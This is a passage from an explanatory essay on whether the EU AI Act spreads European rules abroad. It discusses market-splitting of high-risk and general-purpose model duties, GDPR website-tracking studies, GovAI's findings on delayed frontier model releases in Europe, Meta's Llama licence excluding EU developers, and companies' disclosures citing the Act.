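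The law gives companies some reason to split high-risk systems by market. The European Commission's *Article 10* keeps the draft's requirement that data be representative. Paragraph 4 also keeps the requirement that the data account for the geographical setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company that trained a hiring tool on American applicants might need French data before selling it in France, and adding that data might not make the tool any better for employers in Ohio.

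However, the text does not require a model trained only on European data. Under paragraph 3, a combination of data sets can meet the requirement for representative data, so a developer could add European records to a worldwide collection and train one model on both. Whether a developer does this depends on how much applicants and jobs differ between countries. Companies that already build a separate model for each employer, as in Engler's example, have little reason to combine the data.

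These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Engler, Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulated products to show some of the strongest worldwide effects, so the best test of their forecasts has yet to come. That test may be weaker than they expected, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit some of the requirements where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

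Prohibited practices are the easiest to split by market. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, which took effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. A company can stop offering emotion recognition to European employers and keep selling it elsewhere without a second model, as long as it can keep the European customers out.

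### Keeping a model out of Europe

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions of the Commission's guidelines, a developer might not count as a model's provider if it clearly excludes distribution in the EU, including distribution inside other companies' products. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties.

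Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a developer that has not explicitly excluded the EU market is generally still the provider if it supplies a model to a customer outside the EU and the customer then puts it into a product for Europe. Excluding the EU market requires no technical change to the model.

This makes the decision to sell in Europe divisible even where the training run is not. The importing company would have to publish a summary of training content for a model it did not train, perhaps without knowing what the data contained. Some companies will probably choose another model to avoid this, which would make the developer's exclusion more effective than its wording alone would make it.

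The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe, 3 percent of worldwide turnover is 30 percent of a year's European revenue. The threat of a fine that large gives companies that need the European market a strong reason to comply, and gives others some reason to leave.

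The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would not affect sales in other countries, because the Act defines the market as the EU's. For now, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When EU compliance is not enough abroad

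A company can sell one EU-compliant product everywhere without spreading EU rules abroad. Bradford's theory requires the EU's rule to be the strictest, and the AI Act does not always meet that condition. The EU can legislate only within the powers its member states give it, and it wrote the Act largely as a product safety law under its power to regulate the single market. Other governments can legislate on fundamental rights directly. A hiring system that meets the Act's data and documentation requirements might still break a foreign discrimination law, and its maker would then have to add further measures or build a different version.

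The gap is wider for products that the Act hardly regulates, such as many recommender systems, where other governments may be stricter. It is narrower for the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU regulated early and in detail. Even for these models, copyright law can differ between markets. A developer might respect every European opt-out and still lose in an American court, which would apply the fair use test regardless of whether the author opted out under EU law.

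## What companies have done

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little record yet of how companies respond to them. The best measurements concern an older law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. It gave websites a similar choice between treating European visitors differently and giving everyone the European level of protection. Bradford uses data privacy as a main example of technical non-divisibility, so this case should favor her theory.

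### Websites under the GDPR

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies to comply with the GDPR and applied them to users everywhere. Many commentators took this as a sign that separating Europeans from everyone else was too expensive. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter 2022) examines whether other companies did the same. It compares privacy policies collected weekly from 693 websites between late November 2017 and October 2019, using text-analysis software and some coding by hand.

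A large share of the American services changed their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant terms for everyone. Most of those that brought their policies into compliance deliberately limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans. A company can do this in a single document by adding a section that applies only to people in the EU. In ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google's and Facebook's decisions "outliers, not the norm".

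Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of treating customers differently had much to do with why some companies applied the strict privacy rules worldwide. He suggests that they wanted good publicity or a brand known for privacy. Bradford counts both cost and reputation as sources of the Brussels Effect, but Frankenreiter argues for treating them separately. If duplication costs drive the decision, a company may follow the strict rule abroad even though both it and its customers there would be better off under the local one. If reputation drives it, the company is offering foreign customers protection that it expects them to value.

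*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict this. The researchers measured websites' behavior rather than their stated policies. Web pages often contact other companies' servers for advertising, visitor statistics or video, and these requests can carry data about the visitor. They counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted at 33 points between May 2017 and November 2018, and sorted the sites by the location of their owners and audiences. About 62 percent had both outside the EU, the only combination the GDPR does not cover.

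Third-party requests fell as soon as the GDPR took effect, even on sites it did not cover, which Peukert and colleagues read as a hint of a Brussels Effect. But requests soon resumed their earlier growth, and sites outside the EU returned to their old level faster than European ones. Third-party cookies, which let an outside company recognise the same device again, showed a more lasting decrease. On sites outside the law's scope, the average number of outside domains setting cookies fell by less than 2 percent, from 6.54 before the GDPR to 6.42 after it. On European sites with European audiences, it fell by about 6 percent. These are simple averages over the months before and after, so they blur any sudden change.

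The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different things. A website can remove a tracker from its pages for all visitors and still give only Europeans a right to have their data deleted. Frankenreiter was also interested in companies that had to decide how to treat two groups of customers, whereas most of the sites outside the GDPR's scope in the other study had few European visitors or none. Those sites had no separate European version to maintain, so a wish to avoid duplication can't explain most of their change. Peukert and colleagues mention that companies outside the EU were unsure whether the law applied to them, while the maximum fine had risen to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Some site owners may have removed trackers as a precaution and restored them once the risk looked smaller. The companies supplying the trackers may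 also have changed their services for everyone.

Both studies have limits. One relies on privacy policies, which are an imperfect guide to what companies do with data. Peukert and colleagues had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so they relied on the timing of the drop, and they followed the sites for only six months afterwards. They identified sites with a European audience by domain name, language or traffic ranking in EU countries, but a site could fail all three tests and still have some European visitors.

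A more recent measurement supports Frankenreiter's view that websites can separate their visitors. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes researchers who visited 525 globally popular sites from virtual machines in ten places, including Germany, Spain, India and California. Visits from the EU countries produced 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers than visits to the same sites from elsewhere. Popular websites now routinely serve different pages depending on the visitor's location.

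The two website studies are good evidence of how companies might adapt an AI product for Europe, but poor evidence of whether they would train a separate model. People mostly reach a chatbot through a website or an app, and its developer can use the same location checks to show Europeans a different notice, consent screen or set of privacy options. The developer can make all of these changes after training the model. Removing a tracker from a page costs almost nothing compared with a second training run, and no website in either study faced a decision of that size. However, the GDPR also applies to personal data that developers use to train models, and its effects on AI companies have been more noticeable there.

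### Slower releases of language models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares access to new language models in the EU and the UK with access in the United States. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

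GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay or non-release. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other reasons such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 appear to include both EU and UK cases, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text-only models.

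The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, put this finding in its headline. But the Act had little opportunity to cause delays, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, asked policymakers more generally to consider delayed access when they design AI rules, in Markeviciute (2026), *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

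The EU had more delays than Britain, even though British data protection law is still much like the EU's. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If some feature of the models had broken the rules, launches should have been delayed about equally in both places. The difference suggests that companies were often waiting to learn what regulators would accept.

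GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, reached European users of the company's web app 71 days after American users. But European developers got access through the API, which lets other software use the model, on the same day as Americans. Anthropic was therefore already selling the trained model in Europe while it held back its consumer product. The summary does not identify the law behind this delay.

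The 11 percent figure gives minor models the same weight as flagships and covers only four American companies. It also combines eight years, during which delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be the greater barrier. Several recent models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available Fable model and the restricted access it had given to Mythos.

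Other laws have played a part in individual cases. In a note, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links delays at OpenAI to the AI Act, delays at Meta to the GDPR, and delays at Apple to the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. In November 2024 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still nine months away, so any delay the Act caused at OpenAI was in anticipation of those duties.

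### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's exclusion of European developers from some of its Llama models is a more deliberate split than a late launch. Llama models have open weights, meaning that developers can download the trained model and run it themselves under Meta's licence. For multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds that licence from people who live in the European Union and companies whose main place of business is there. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product containing such a model.

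The restriction therefore depends on where the developer is based. In its answers to developers' questions, Meta confirms that a company based outside the EU may build a product on these models and sell it to customers in the EU. A software company in Boston could do this, while its competitor in Berlin could not. Meta put the same restriction in its policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. For the main Llama 3.3 model it excluded nobody, since that model handles only text, as Meta's team confirmed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in reply to ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*

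The clause gives no reason. Taylor Wessing attributes Meta's delays to the GDPR, which fits GovAI's finding that personal training data and non-text models caused the most difficulty. But the licence is an odd solution to a problem with training data, because the same model can still reach Europeans inside an American product. It would also be a poor way to avoid the AI Act. The Commission's later guidelines let a developer avoid a provider's duties only if it also excludes distribution in the EU within other companies' products, and Meta expressly allows such distribution.

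Meta's current position is less restrictive, though not all its products launch in Europe at the same time as elsewhere. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) that Meta renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API on 9 July 2026 and removed the ban on multimodal access from the EU. This change applies to Meta's hosted service, not to the separate licence for downloading Llama 4. Europeans did not immediately gain access, because the API's public preview was open only in the United States, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a report on the launch of Muse Spark 1.1.

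Muse Spark, the first of Meta's newer models, can process images, video and audio. Meta made it available on launch day wherever it offered the Meta AI app and website, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026). Consumers in many countries could therefore use the model while Meta introduced developer access and product features in stages, with the features starting in the United States.

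*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta has also returned to open weights, with new models in August 2026. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that whether to publish weights is partly a question of EU compliance, because only a genuinely free and open-source licence brings the AI Act's exemption from some documentation duties. A licence that refused European developers would be hard to call free and open-source, so the Act gives Meta a modest reason not to repeat the Llama exclusion.

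### Splitting distribution and splitting production

The Llama licence and the delayed launches show that a company can divide its distribution by market. Meta used a paragraph in its licence to withhold Llama 4's multimodal models from developers in the EU, and Anthropic kept its web app closed to Europeans for 71 days. Neither step required a second training run or even a second fine-tuned version, so neither shows that a company built separate models for different markets.

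Researchers can also infer little about the eventual product from a delay alone. During the wait, a company might change its model and keep the change for customers everywhere, which would be a Brussels Effect. It might add a consent screen for Europeans, which would be differentiation at a late stage. Or it might change nothing and launch once regulators have explained the rules. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to compare the European and American products after both were on sale, much as the tracking researchers compared the same websites from different countries. They could ask a language model identical questions from Frankfurt and Chicago, but different answers would not show whether the company had changed the model or only a filter around it.

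When a company withholds a model from a market, that is some indirect evidence about the cost of making a separate version for it. If a compliant European version had been cheap to make, Meta would have had less reason to turn European developers away. Its choice is consistent with the model being expensive to divide and Meta not wanting to apply the European rule worldwide. Bradford expects a company in that position to adopt the European standard everywhere, because she assumes it cannot afford to give up the European market.

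Meta gave up very little here because it was not selling access to Llama. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the Meta Model API as the company's first paid access to its models. Losing European developers who could not download Llama reduced Meta's influence and perhaps hurt its reputation, but hardly affected its revenue. Companies based elsewhere could still bring the models to European customers. In the cost model, a company decides whether to stay in Europe before it decides whether to make a second version, and leaving cost Meta little for this product. A company that charges European customers for its models has more to lose, which may be one reason Meta's rate of delays and non-releases was higher than its competitors'.

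### Companies that mention the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has collected information on how almost 3,000 companies around the world say they use AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* presents this as a sign that the Act could become the global default. The summary of Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) says that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act.

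A mention of the EU AI Act in a company's disclosures does not prove a Brussels Effect, even if the company is based outside the EU. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and a multinational large enough to publish disclosures about AI governance quite likely has European customers. If it mentions the Act because it has to comply in Europe, it is only obeying local law.

The proportion is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample are foreign, because the same figure could accompany strong or weak interest abroad. If a sample had 2,000 companies based outside the EU and 1,000 inside it, and 300 from each group cited the Act, half of the companies citing it would be foreign. But only 15 percent of the foreign companies would have cited it, compared with 30 percent of the EU companies.

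Even a foreign company with no European business might mention the Act without adopting it, for example to warn investors about a future cost or to explain why it has stayed out of Europe. The Brussels Times article accepts that mentions in company policies are not the real test, though its own test is whether the Act protects people affected by AI. It also argues that separate governance systems for different markets may be too complex and inefficient to run. That is plausible for record-keeping and internal review, which are mostly fixed costs, but a company could use one review process everywhere and still sell different products.

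The privacy policies of language-model providers show much less sign of the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary, and that only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the Act, in a supplementary document. This is also weak evidence, because the Act's main duties for these companies do not concern privacy policies, and the study appeared only months after those duties began to apply.

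The public summaries of training data are a more direct record of what the Act has made companies do. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from AIAL, an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, counted 39 published summaries in the first week of August 2026 and estimated that 20 more models should have had one. The estimate excludes older models, whose deadline is in 2027. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. People in any country can read the published summaries. A company can write a summary without changing how it trains the model.
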